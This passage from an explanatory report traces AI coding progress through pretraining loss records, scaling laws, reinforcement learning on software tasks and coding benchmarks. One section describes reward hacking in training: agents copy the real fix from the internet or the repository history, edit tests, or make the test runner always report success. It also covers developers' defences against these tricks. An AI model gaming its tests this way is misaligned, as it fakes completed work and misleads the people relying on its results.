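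The arrangement of the data matters too. In another experiment, the team placed each program next to its translation instead of shuffling them. For models with 7 billion parameters, this raised the average score across five languages on a test of writing programs from 32.5% to 33.8%. The scores for some languages changed much more, with Java rising from 14.6% to 32.3% and Python falling from 34.2% to 26.2%.

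In Yang and colleagues' final formula, the data exponent is 0.69 and the size exponent is 0.22. In Luo and colleagues' earlier fit, they are 0.30 and 0.49. Taken literally, the newer formula implies that the best ratio of data to parameters falls as budgets grow, whereas Luo and colleagues found that it rises. The teams used different data, and the newer fit also covers translation, so both results may be right for their own settings. But developers can't safely reuse exponents from someone else's experiment, and Luo and colleagues warn that their constants depend on the setup.

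### OpenAI's record

Academic teams can't afford to test these scaling laws at the scale of the leading models, and companies rarely publish their results. But in November 2026, Pachocki of OpenAI released the loss of 13 base models (models that have finished pretraining but not post-training). He proposed that developers use such figures to agree on limits to AI development.

All the figures come from the test on OpenAI's own code. OpenAI's researchers had relied on this test for years, and *GPT 4.5* quotes one of them joking that "a model is its monorepo loss". A monorepo is a single repository that holds a company's code.

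GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70.

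A model's loss depends on the test code and on how the developer divides that code into units, so losses from different tests are not comparable. For example, the small models in Luo and colleagues' study had losses of about 0.25, but they were not better than GPT-4 at predicting code. Anthropic and OpenAI each use their own code, so they can compare only how fast their losses fall.

Loss did not fall steadily across OpenAI's models. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that it dropped from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, then barely changed for almost three years. GPT-4.5, a larger model, predicted better, but GPT-5.2 was back near GPT-4's level. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3.

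Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the record. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier pace and about one year at the later pace.

The factor of seven is a rough estimate. The first line averages a sharp drop and a long plateau, and it falls by only about 0.07 between late 2022 and February 2026, less than the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone. The second line is fitted to only a few months of models. Still, OpenAI's loss clearly fell faster in 2026 than during the plateau, and METR left an even newer internal model out of the fit.

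### Why did the loss start falling faster?

Steady growth in compute would not produce this pattern under the standard formula. In Luo and colleagues' Chinchilla fit, limited model size and data together add 0.043 to the loss of the best of the three large models. Ten times the compute would cut that to 0.028, and another ten times to 0.018, so each step lowers the loss by less than the one before. For the fall to get steeper, OpenAI must have increased its compute much faster than before, found a better way to train, or changed something that affects the measurement.

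One possibility is that OpenAI was catching up. The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud as the combined result of two years of research. Spud appeared around March 2026, close to the bend in METR's graph. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of accumulated improvements and then drew on computing power it could not use before. Outsiders estimate that a large training run takes three to four months, so the five to six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would have left enough time for another one.

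This explanation fits the timing and the long plateau, and gw presents it as the explanation that alternatives must improve on, not as established fact. If OpenAI was working through a backlog, its progress should slow once the backlog runs out.

Evidence from Anthropic suggests that catching up may not be the full explanation. In December, Kaplan published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the curve includes an unreleased model from November 2026 with a much lower loss than its predecessors. A backlog at OpenAI would not explain a drop at a competitor, but one model is not enough to establish a common trend.

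Better training methods are another candidate. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOPs each, in many cases far less. That limit is almost 20,000 times the compute of Luo and colleagues' largest runs, but McCandlish says it is less than people tend to assume. Another company, Magic, reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* that it matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, with about 50 times less compute, on tests that included private code. A scaling law describes one way of training, so its predictions are too pessimistic when a better method moves the whole curve.

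AI may have contributed to those methods. *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026) reports that models have begun to suggest ideas for pretraining algorithms. Pachocki thinks many fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably arrive as soon as 2027. The loss record can't separate AI's contribution from that of human researchers or larger computers. A graph of loss against compute would help, and Raschka has asked for one.

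The bend could also be partly an artefact of measurement, a worry Mowshowitz attributes to the philosopher Toby Ord. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. It also switched to a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for this. Longer tokens are usually harder to predict, so the switch could have made the plateau look flatter than it was. But the switch happened in 2024, so it can't explain a fall that began in 2026. Mowshowitz doubts that an artefact explains the curve's shape, and the drop at Anthropic, on different code, is another reason to doubt it.

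### Does a lower loss mean a better programmer?

A model that predicts text well can also compress it, because likely tokens take fewer bits to store. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) used this idea to compare language models by how many bits each needed per character, which avoids much of the problem of different tokenizers. On every coding benchmark, scores rose in nearly a straight line as the number of bits fell, with correlations between −0.9 and −1.

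In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to newer specialist code models but found no clear correlation. They suspected the tests were at fault. The earlier study had used three Python completion benchmarks, and many base models fail such tests because they answer in the wrong format, not because they can't program.

Xuyang and colleagues therefore chose a wider range of tasks: writing code in many languages, querying databases, repairing programs, explaining them and working out what they do without running them. They also briefly fine-tuned every model to answer in a usable form, using 4,995 examples drawn from the kind of code already in its training data. This cut StarCoder2-3B's empty answers on one benchmark from 136 to 1. They stopped this training once almost all of a model's answers were readable, to avoid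 teaching it new skills.

With these changes, a strong relationship appeared across models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The number of bits per character had a correlation of −0.956 with the logarithm of the score, which amounts to:

score ≈ k × e^(−m × bits per character)

Here k and m are positive constants. Equal drops in bits multiply the score by the same factor. If one drop took a model from 20% to 30%, another of the same size would take it to 45%. The pattern can't continue forever, since no score can exceed 100%. The researchers chose the logarithm after comparing how well different curves fitted, so the exact shape is less certain than the general link between bits and score.

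A comparison of existing models can't show that lower loss caused better programming, because the models differ in many other ways. More controlled studies have had mixed results. In research reviewed by *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), loss corresponded closely to ability when the pretraining data stayed the same, even if the model's size and design changed. But when other researchers tried to predict performance on individual tasks from the scale of training, as few as 39% of the tasks improved reliably.

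*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) also found that models of different sizes, trained in different ways, fell on a single curve linking loss to later performance. For HumanEval, however, it measured performance by how well a model predicted the reference solution, because the small models solved almost no problems. This is weak evidence about programming, because Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs can resemble the reference.

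It may be better to leave out the loss altogether. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predicted benchmark scores directly from compute:

−log Q = A/C^α

Q is the share of problems solved, C is the training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. The formula produces an S-shaped curve, so gains are large in the middle and shrink near the top. For example, halving −log Q three times raises a score of 20% to 45%, then 67%, then 82%.

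The Apple team ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters, trained on a mixture with 15% code. They fitted the formula to the smaller runs and used it to predict the results of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. On HumanEval, the predictions of pass@1 were off by an average of 1.7 percentage points. On LBPP, another programming test, they were off by 1.5 points, but scores there were lower, so the error came to 13% of the score. Predicting the loss first and then the score worked less well, because errors in the first step carried over into the second.

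The same approach covers repeated attempts. Krajewski and colleagues added the number of attempts, k, to the formula:

log(−log Q) = log A + α log C + β log k + δ log C × log k

The constants here are fitted again, and those that reduce failures are negative. The last term lets the benefit of extra attempts vary with the model's strength. In the HumanEval data, extra attempts helped models with more compute by a larger factor. OpenAI had made a related forecast of GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, using models trained with a thousand times less compute. Performance across many problems improved smoothly with scale, although on some individual problems it got worse before it improved.

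All of these forecasts concern pretraining. Once models have also had different amounts of post-training, loss becomes a much poorer guide to skill. Anthropic compared the two for several OpenAI models, using its own index of general capability, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the results:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
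| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are the fairest pair to compare, because OpenAI trained neither to reason at length before answering. The one with the lower loss scored ten points higher. But o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, but scored 130, 133 and 140.

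Progress in loss and in capability has also sped up at different times. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2026), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, notes that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast on Epoch AI's capability index in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, while their loss was almost flat. In 2026 the loss fell sharply while two capability indexes stayed on trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a hypothesis from METR that could explain the mismatch. Models may differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens, as they do when they reason through a problem step by step, and the loss does not measure that gain.

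## What does reinforcement learning on software tasks add?

OpenAI's o3 is far more capable than GPT-4o, even though the two had almost the same pretraining loss. Most of the gain must have come from post-training and the longer reasoning it made possible. A central part of post-training is reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, in which an automatic check, such as a test suite, determines which of the model's attempts to reinforce.

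### One training step

Suppose a program that should print ten names runs its loop eleven times and crashes. A user reports the crash, and a programmer fixes it by changing `<=` to `<` and adds a test that prints ten names. To turn this into a training task, a developer builds a task environment, a package containing the project as it stood before the fix, the user's report, an automatic grader and the other software the project needs to run. The agent can't see the new test until it has finished.

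Microsoft AI gave MAI-Thinking-1 two tools for such tasks, one for running commands and one for editing files. An agent might use them to reproduce the crash, find the loop and change its condition. When the agent stops or runs out of time, the grader runs the tests. Tests that failed before the programmer's fix and passed after it show whether the bug is gone, and tests that passed both times show whether the agent broke anything else. In the simplest scheme, an attempt that passes all of these tests gets a reward of 1, and any other attempt gets 0.

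The model attempts each task many times, so that training can compare the attempts with one another. A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), gives each attempt an advantage, which measures how much better it did than its group:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

Rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, and std(R) is the standard deviation, or spread, of the group's rewards. If two of eight attempts pass, the mean is 0.25 and the spread is 0.43. Each passing attempt then has an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one −0.58. If only one attempt passes, its advantage is +2.65, so a rare success counts for more. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the task.

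Training then adjusts the weights to make the tokens in passing attempts more likely and those in failing attempts less likely. For each token, it tries to increase this quantity:

min(r × A, clip(r) × A)

Here r is the token's new probability divided by its probability when the model made the attempt. The clip function limits r, so one lucky attempt cannot change the model too much. With Microsoft AI's settings, a passing attempt stops raising a token's probability once it reaches 2.5 to 5 times its old value, and a failing attempt stops lowering it once it falls to 0.4 times its old value.

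This assigns credit coarsely because every token in an attempt shares the same advantage. When an attempt passes, training reinforces its mistaken steps along with the edit that fixed the loop. Over many attempts, useful steps appear more often in passing attempts than in failing ones, so the noise partly averages out.

*DeepSeek-V3.2*, a report on an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, leaves out the division by the spread, so the advantages in the example with two passes would be +0.75 and −0.25. Dividing gives relatively more weight to tasks that the model almost always passes or almost always fails. Microsoft AI divides by the spread but drops the most extreme tasks. It first makes 16 attempts at a problem and continues only if 5–80% succeed. It then makes another 128 attempts and trains on them only if 10–80% succeed.

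Generating these attempts uses most of the computing power. In Microsoft AI's largest run, 4,096 of the 4,864 chips generated attempts, and the other 768 updated the weights.

### Making tasks in bulk

GitHub holds millions of bug reports with matching fixes, but few of them come with a working copy of the software. In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) extracted 64,689 tasks from 358 Python repositories and built environments for some of them, which yielded 2,438 usable tasks from 11 repositories. Building the environments took about 200 hours of human work, because old code often runs only with old versions of the libraries it depends on.

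Pan and colleagues used the tests to select examples for imitation, which is simpler than reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters on 491 successful attempts at the tasks by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 7.0% to 20.6%. Fine-tuning the model on its own successful attempts instead was ineffective.

In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) made tasks much more cheaply by building one working environment per repository and then breaking the code in many ways. They had a language model insert bugs or rewrite functions from their descriptions. They also undid old fixes, combined several bugs and used a program to make random changes, such as swapping one operator for another. They kept a change only if it broke a test that had passed before, and about half of the changes did. A language model then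 wrote the bug reports. This produced 50,137 tasks from 128 repositories for $1,360, less than three cents each, and took about 20 hours of human work.

The team fine-tuned the same 32-billion-parameter model on 5,016 successful attempts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which raised its score by 33.4 points to 40.2%. Some of the advantage over SWE-Gym came from having ten times as many examples and a stronger model to imitate. With 500 examples from older models, the model scored 28.2%.

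Inserted bugs may differ from the ones programmers make. In a comparison using a smaller model, Yang and colleagues got the best results from bugs made by undoing real fixes (9.2%), but bugs made by rewriting functions (8.8%) or making random changes (8.6%) did about as well, given the margins of error. Bugs that a language model inserted on request gave worse results (5.7%). *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) criticises SWE-smith for containing too many logic errors and too few of the mismatches between components that are common in large projects. Its own tasks come from 5,200 real repositories. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) combines the two approaches by training a model on real fixes in reverse, so that it learns to turn correct code into realistic buggy code. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes using both real pull requests and inserted bugs.

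*SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025), from Meta, trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model without running any code, by comparing the model's proposed fix with the programmer's. A badly formatted answer received −1, and any other answer received a score from 0 to 1 for how closely its text matched the programmer's fix. This method can use millions of pull requests that have no working environment, but the reward can be badly wrong. A fix that leaves `<=` in place of `<` may match almost perfectly and still crash, while a correct fix that rewrites the loop may score poorly. The team acknowledges that the method may discourage equally good alternatives. An all-or-nothing reward for an exact match worked worse, because the model almost never received it.

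Language models have since taken over most of the manual work. For DeepSeek-V3.2, an agent built environments from pull requests in languages including Python, Java and C++ by installing the software and running the tests. DeepSeek kept an environment only if the pull request's real fix made at least one failing test pass and broke none. This produced 24,667 programming tasks, almost 30% of the model's agent tasks.

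Developers also buy tasks. Microsoft AI collected 160,000 competition-style programming problems in 17 languages and got some of them from outside vendors because good sets of tests are hard to find elsewhere. It checked that reference solutions passed every test.

| Project | Software tasks | Source of tasks | Main training method | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 2,438 | real fixes, 11 repositories | imitation of 491 successes | 7.0% → 20.6% |
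| SWE-smith | 50,137 | mostly inserted bugs, 128 repositories | imitation of 5,016 successes | 6.8% → 40.2% |
| SWE-RL | up to 51,200 | real fixes, code not run | reinforcement learning | 41.0% after training |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24,667 | real fixes, many languages | reinforcement learning | 73.1% after training |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | 265,617 | real fixes, 94,044 repositories | reinforcement learning | 73.5% after training |

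The projects started from different models, so the table does not show which tasks are best. MAI-Thinking-1 had more than ten times as many tasks built from real fixes as DeepSeek-V3.2 and scored almost the same.

### How much of the gain is skill?

Together AI published a clearer before-and-after comparison. Its agent, DeepSWE, earned a reward only when it submitted an answer that passed all the tests. Over 200 steps of reinforcement learning, the agent's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 23% to 42%.

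A large rise in score can partly reflect better formatting. Wei and colleagues gave their models the right files and asked for a single fix. The original Llama solved 5.4% of the problems and the trained model solved 34.8%. But the original formatted its answers correctly only 12.2% of the time, compared with 95.6% after training. Among correctly formatted answers, the original's success rate was higher, at about 44% compared with 36%. The rise from 5.4% to 34.8% therefore greatly overstates the gain in programming skill. Training didn't necessarily make the model a worse programmer, though, because the original may have formatted its answers correctly mainly on easier problems.

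A model that Wei and colleagues trained to imitate examples based on the same pull requests is a better comparison. It formatted 96.2% of its answers correctly but solved only 29.6% of the problems, so reinforcement learning added about five percentage points beyond imitation.

Reinforcement learning also improved other skills. The model trained with it rose from 60.5% to 71.6% on a test of working out a program's input from its output, and from 63.2% to 73.7% on competition mathematics. Most of the mathematics gain came from formatting, since the gain shrank to 2.8 points when the researchers accepted answers in either of two formats. The model trained by imitation got worse, on average, at tasks outside its training.

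Microsoft AI found the opposite pattern. Training its model to answer mathematics and science questions in one go helped with software engineering, but training on agent tasks neither helped nor harmed its ability to answer those questions. Meta's starting model had little training in long reasoning, so almost any training of that kind might have helped it, while Microsoft AI already trained its model for reasoning directly.

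### The training of MAI-Thinking-1

Microsoft AI started with 102 million public pull requests and kept the 4.87 million merged ones that changed fewer than 15 files, included both code and tests, and had a linked bug report or similar request. An agent then tried to build an environment for each.

| Stage | Tasks left | Share of the 4.87 million |
|---|---|---|
| The software builds and its tests run | 2.08 million | 42.8% |
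| The real fix makes a failing test pass | 745,452 | 15.3% |
| The grader gives the right result repeatedly | 265,617 | 5.5% |

For the last check, Microsoft AI confirmed over several trials that the grader rejected an empty answer and accepted the real fix. It removed tasks whose test results varied between runs, because these would reward or punish the model at random.

A task can be poor even if its grader works. Some bug reports contained little more than a request to "fix things", while the hidden tests checked for something specific. Microsoft AI used an agent to score each task for clarity, test quality, feasibility and the risk of giving the answer away, and to rewrite weak descriptions. It also had models create new bugs and tests for working environments whose original tasks had failed these checks.

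The code-heavy training run combined these tasks with competition programming, mathematics, science and general tool use, such as booking travel or managing an inventory. The mathematics and science made the run more stable. Microsoft AI tracked the agent's score on SWE-bench Verified throughout and describes its gains as log-linear over thousands of steps, meaning each doubling of the steps added about the same number of points. The finished model scored 73.5%.

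The model with that score combines the skills of three specialists. Microsoft AI trained one for reasoning, one for agent work, and one for helpfulness and safety, then trained a single model on their successful attempts. A final, lighter round of reinforcement learning mainly improved that model's safety and style.

The agent's habits also changed during training. In examples that Microsoft AI selected, weaker versions started editing early, struggled to match the file's exact spacing, and declared the job done after rereading their changes. Stronger versions first looked through the code and tests for evidence, and later ran the project's unit tests. Some of this carried over to unfamiliar work. The model solved 46.0% of the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, although Microsoft AI had not trained it on tasks of that kind.

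### Does more training keep helping?

Pretraining loss falls ever more slowly as compute grows, but has no obvious end point in current data. A pass rate cannot exceed 100%, so its curve must flatten. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, therefore fitted an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate after training with compute C, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A now stands for the pass rate that the model approaches as compute grows without limit. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

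Suppose a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60% and reaches the halfway point, 40%, after 10,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). With B = 1, its pass rate changes as follows:

| GPU-hours | Pass rate | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 33.3% | 5.3 points |
| 10,000 | 40.0% | 6.7 points |
| 20,000 | 46.7% | 6.7 points |
| 40,000 | 52.0% | 5.3 points |
| 80,000 | 55.6% | 3.6 points |

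The formula separates changes that raise the ceiling from changes that only help the model approach it sooner, which are easy to confuse in a short run. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey of the field, reports that the study took more than 400,000 GPU-hours and that using a larger model had the greatest effect. The larger model matched and then overtook a model with 8 billion parameters using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. The curve also kept its shape when the team trained on mathematics and code together.

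Khatri and colleagues measured pass rates on 1,000 held-out problems that resembled the training problems. Smooth improvement on these problems does not guarantee equally smooth improvement on unfamiliar software.

It is also hard to locate the ceiling in advance. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the flattening usually appears only late, after far more training than most researchers can afford. Before that point, a simpler formula works about as well:

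R(C) = R₀ + b × log(C/C_ref)

C_ref is a reference amount of compute, and b sets how much each doubling adds. In the example above, the two doublings around the halfway point each add 6.7 points, so data from there would fit a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Microsoft AI's log-linear gains could therefore still reach a ceiling with more compute. The researchers also used the formulas to predict the results of up to twice as much training. The forecasts were reliable for mathematics but less so for coding, where training was noisier.

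Developers have so far continued to see gains from more training. DeepSeek's post-training budget exceeded 10% of its pretraining cost. Its model improved steadily as that budget grew, and the company expects further gains from increasing it. Cognition, which makes programming agents, greatly increased its number of training environments and reports in *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* that its model kept improving with more training steps. Its staff also noticed that the model thought too long and checked its work too often.

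### More work at the time of use

A developer can also get better answers from a trained model by letting it use more computing power on each task. The model can write a longer chain of reasoning, or make several attempts and submit the best one.

DeepSeek trained a variant of its model, called Speciale, with a weaker penalty for long answers. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, Speciale scored 88.7% using about 27,000 tokens per answer, while the standard model scored 83.3% using 16,000. On problems from the contest site Codeforces, Speciale achieved a rating of 2701 using 77,000 tokens per answer, compared with 2386 for the standard model using 42,000. The two versions were trained differently, so longer answers may not explain the whole gap. Length alone also doesn't determine quality, because Gemini 3.0 Pro reached about the same Codeforces rating as Speciale with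 22,000 tokens.

Microsoft AI tested MAI-Thinking-1 on LiveCodeBench at two output limits, changing nothing else. The model scored 87.3% with a limit of 128,000 tokens and 87.7% with 256,000. The gain was small probably because most answers already fit within the lower limit.

Making several attempts helps only if something can pick out a good one. Pan and colleagues trained a second model, called a verifier, to estimate whether an attempt had succeeded. Choosing the attempt it rated highest raised their score on SWE-bench Verified from 20.6% to 32.0%. Wei and colleagues instead had the model write tests to rank its own proposed fixes. They solved 33.6% of problems with 20 proposals per problem, 40.0% with 160, and only 41.0% with 500. The 41.0% in the table above therefore includes more than seven points gained by generating more proposals at the time of use.

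These gains make models harder to compare. Reinforcement learning teaches a model to use long reasoning well, so the benefits of training and of longer reasoning often appear together.

### How much progress comes from this stage?

One way to estimate what this kind of training adds is to compare progress before and after developers adopted it. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each predicted later results. On three of the measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for models that reason at length before answering and one for models that don't. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. If post-training and longer reasoning caused all of that speedup, they would account for half to two thirds of the recent pace.

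Epoch AI doesn't credit reinforcement learning alone for the acceleration, because developers began using more of it at about the same time as they let models write reasoning tokens and use more compute per answer. Several other accelerating curves fitted almost as well on individual measures. The three measures also lean heavily towards programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Progress on the fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, though the data from before reasoning models covers only about a year. WeirdML allows only five code submissions and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on.

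A second approach compares models with the same pretraining loss. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), measured the loss of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. The smallest had 8 billion parameters and the largest a trillion. He then fitted this formula:

capability = constant − k × loss + 6.9 × years

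Capability is measured by the score on Epoch AI's index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores about 130 and GPT-5 about 150. The formula predicts that a model will score 6.9 points higher than one with the same loss released a year earlier. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the period, so improvement at a fixed loss was 52% as fast (95% confidence interval 35–75%). The result barely changed when Ivanov measured loss on web text instead of code.

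Both methods suggest that roughly half of recent progress came from something other than lower pretraining loss. That half is closer to an upper limit than an estimate of what reinforcement learning on software tasks added, because it also includes gains from reinforcement learning on other subjects, imitation of stronger models and longer reasoning. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models. OpenAI's loss, for instance, stayed almost flat while its reasoning models improved, and the loss then fell quickly in 2026, so the split probably changes from year to year.

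Some of the progress made during reinforcement learning also depends on pretraining. Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a task if it fails every attempt, so better pretraining lets it learn from tasks it would otherwise always fail. A similar effect may explain why Khatri and colleagues' larger model gained much more from the same amount of reinforcement learning compute, though they did not test the cause.

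Ivanov's result implies that a cap on pretraining loss, which Pachocki has suggested developers might agree to, would at most halve the rate of progress. The slowdown could be smaller, because companies would have a strong reason to move their effort into post-training.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the name-printing task. In one, it finds the programmer's fix in the project's saved history and copies it, and the other seven fail. The successful attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a real repair would, so training makes the model more likely to look for fixes this way. This is reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the grader without doing the task as intended.

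Microsoft AI used a language model to review its agent's attempts, and people checked the ones the model flagged. The company found three main kinds of cheating, and each needed its own defence.

The agent sometimes searched the internet for the original pull request, so Microsoft AI cut off internet access or allowed only the connections a task required.

The model also searched the project's local history, which often included the fix. Microsoft AI deleted only the history after the task's starting point, because programmers legitimately use the earlier history. SWE-bench had the same flaw until its maintainers fixed it, so the problem can distort test scores as well as training.

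Tampering with the tests was harder to stop. Microsoft AI restored any test files that the agent had changed and added the hidden tests only when grading began. But an agent can also alter the software that runs the tests so that it always reports success, or redefine what it means for two values to be equal. The company uses language models to detect such tampering and keeps adding defences. It can also filter out these attempts before training a new model on an old one's successes, so that the new model doesn't learn to tamper from them.

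Other developers look for weaknesses in the tasks before training starts. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes an agent that builds a programming task and removes any traces of the solution. Several other agents then attempt the task, and another reviews their work for errors in the task and ways to cheat. This may catch flaws that the first agent missed, but a model in training makes far more attempts than these agents do, and training reinforces any trick that works.

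Tests are still harder to game than graders that rely on judgement. To score helpfulness and safety, Microsoft AI trained a reward model to predict people's ratings on a scale of 1 to 5. In an audit, 87.8% of the responses that broke the company's safety policy scored 3 or more. A model trained on that score alone could have learned to write polished answers to requests it should have refused. Microsoft AI therefore added a separate safety check and gave the minimum reward to any response that failed it.

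## How good have the models become at programming?

The best models can now finish some software tasks that take a human expert about a working week, as Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). In 2021, Codex usually failed to write a single short function. Models improved so quickly in between that researchers repeatedly had to replace their tests with larger and more realistic tasks.

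Most of these tests use tasks with clear instructions and an automatic grader. Models do much worse on work that a colleague would have to judge, and it is unclear whether they are improving as fast at that kind of work.

### From short functions to real repairs

Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval's short functions on a single attempt in July 2021. By June 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 92%, which left little room to tell good models apart.

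Competition problems are harder because the solver has to devise an algorithm. For example, the task might be to find the shortest route through a network of 100,000 roads, and hidden tests check that the program gives the right answer within a couple of seconds. The contest site Codeforces uses a rating system similar to the one in chess. GPT-4 had a rating of 392 in March 2023, in the bottom 5% of contestants. DeepSeek's Speciale reached 2701 in late 2025, well into the grandmaster range. In September 2025, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems from the world finals of the main university contest, one more than the best human team.

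A contest problem fits on a page and requires no knowledge of existing code. SWE-bench, released in October 2023, tests whether a model can resolve real bug reports in an existing project, and checks each fix by running the project's own tests. The original version had 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. Some were unfair because the report was vague or the tests checked for details missing from it. OpenAI therefore had programmers review a sample, and in August 2024 it released 500 approved tasks as SWE-bench Verified.

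The data company Scale AI released SWE-bench Pro in September 2025. Its reference fixes average about 107 lines across four files, whereas many fixes in the older versions change only a few lines. Terminal-Bench covers work outside the code itself, such as building a program from source and recovering a damaged database. Its grader checks the state of the machine when the agent has finished.

| Benchmark | Best score at launch | Later score |
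|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 28.8% (Codex, July 2021) | 92% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024) |
| SWE-bench | 2% (Claude 2, October 2023) | replaced by Verified |
| SWE-bench Verified | 33% (GPT-4o, August 2024) | 94% (Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026) |
| SWE-bench Pro | 23% (GPT-5, September 2025) | 78% (Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | about 50% (GPT-5, November 2025) | 82% (Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026) |

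Developers usually report these scores themselves and choose the agent's tools and time limits, so part of each rise may come from a better setup. Weaker models still have room to improve. MAI-Thinking-1 was released two months after Mythos Preview but scored about 20 points lower on SWE-bench Verified and 36 points lower on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

### Leaked answers and faulty tasks

SWE-bench's fixes are public and hard to keep out of training data, and a high score is less impressive if the model has already seen them. In February 2026, OpenAI found that leading models could reproduce some of the fixes from memory.

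OpenAI also audited 138 of the 500 Verified tasks, chosen because its models often failed them. At least 59% of those audited, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had serious flaws, such as tests that reject correct solutions. A model that scores 94% must be passing many of these flawed tasks, either by guessing what the tests require or by remembering the fix. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which draws on private code and on public code whose licences discourage companies from training on it.

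Faulty tasks affect tests in other subjects too. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of MMLU, a general-knowledge test in which about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. No model can legitimately score much above 93%, and the leading ones have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. The differences between scores this close to the limit may be noise.

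Leaked answers raise scores, while faulty tasks usually lower them. Leaks can also make progress look faster than it is if newer models have memorized more answers. But leaks are unlikely to explain most of the progress on SWE-bench, because scores also rose steeply on the Pro version. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview kept its lead over Claude Opus 4.6 after the company excluded tasks that showed signs of memorization.

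### Would a maintainer accept the fix?

A fix can pass every test and still be unwelcome. Suppose an agent repairs a loop by copying 200 lines of code into a second place and changing one character. The tests pass, but anyone who later edits that code has to edit both copies.

METR asked project maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, to review models' fixes that had passed SWE-bench's tests. The maintainers rejected about half, for poor code quality or for breaking the project's conventions, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). At that rate, a model that scored 80% would have ready-to-use fixes for about 40% of the problems. Maintainers also reject some fixes written by people, so the gap between models and human programmers is smaller than this suggests.

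The finding implies that the scores overstate how many fixes are usable. Its effect on the trend depends on whether newer models write cleaner code. If maintainers always rejected half of the passing fixes, usable fixes would grow in proportion to the scores. But if code quality improved more slowly than test scores, the benchmark would exaggerate progress.

### Measuring tasks in human time

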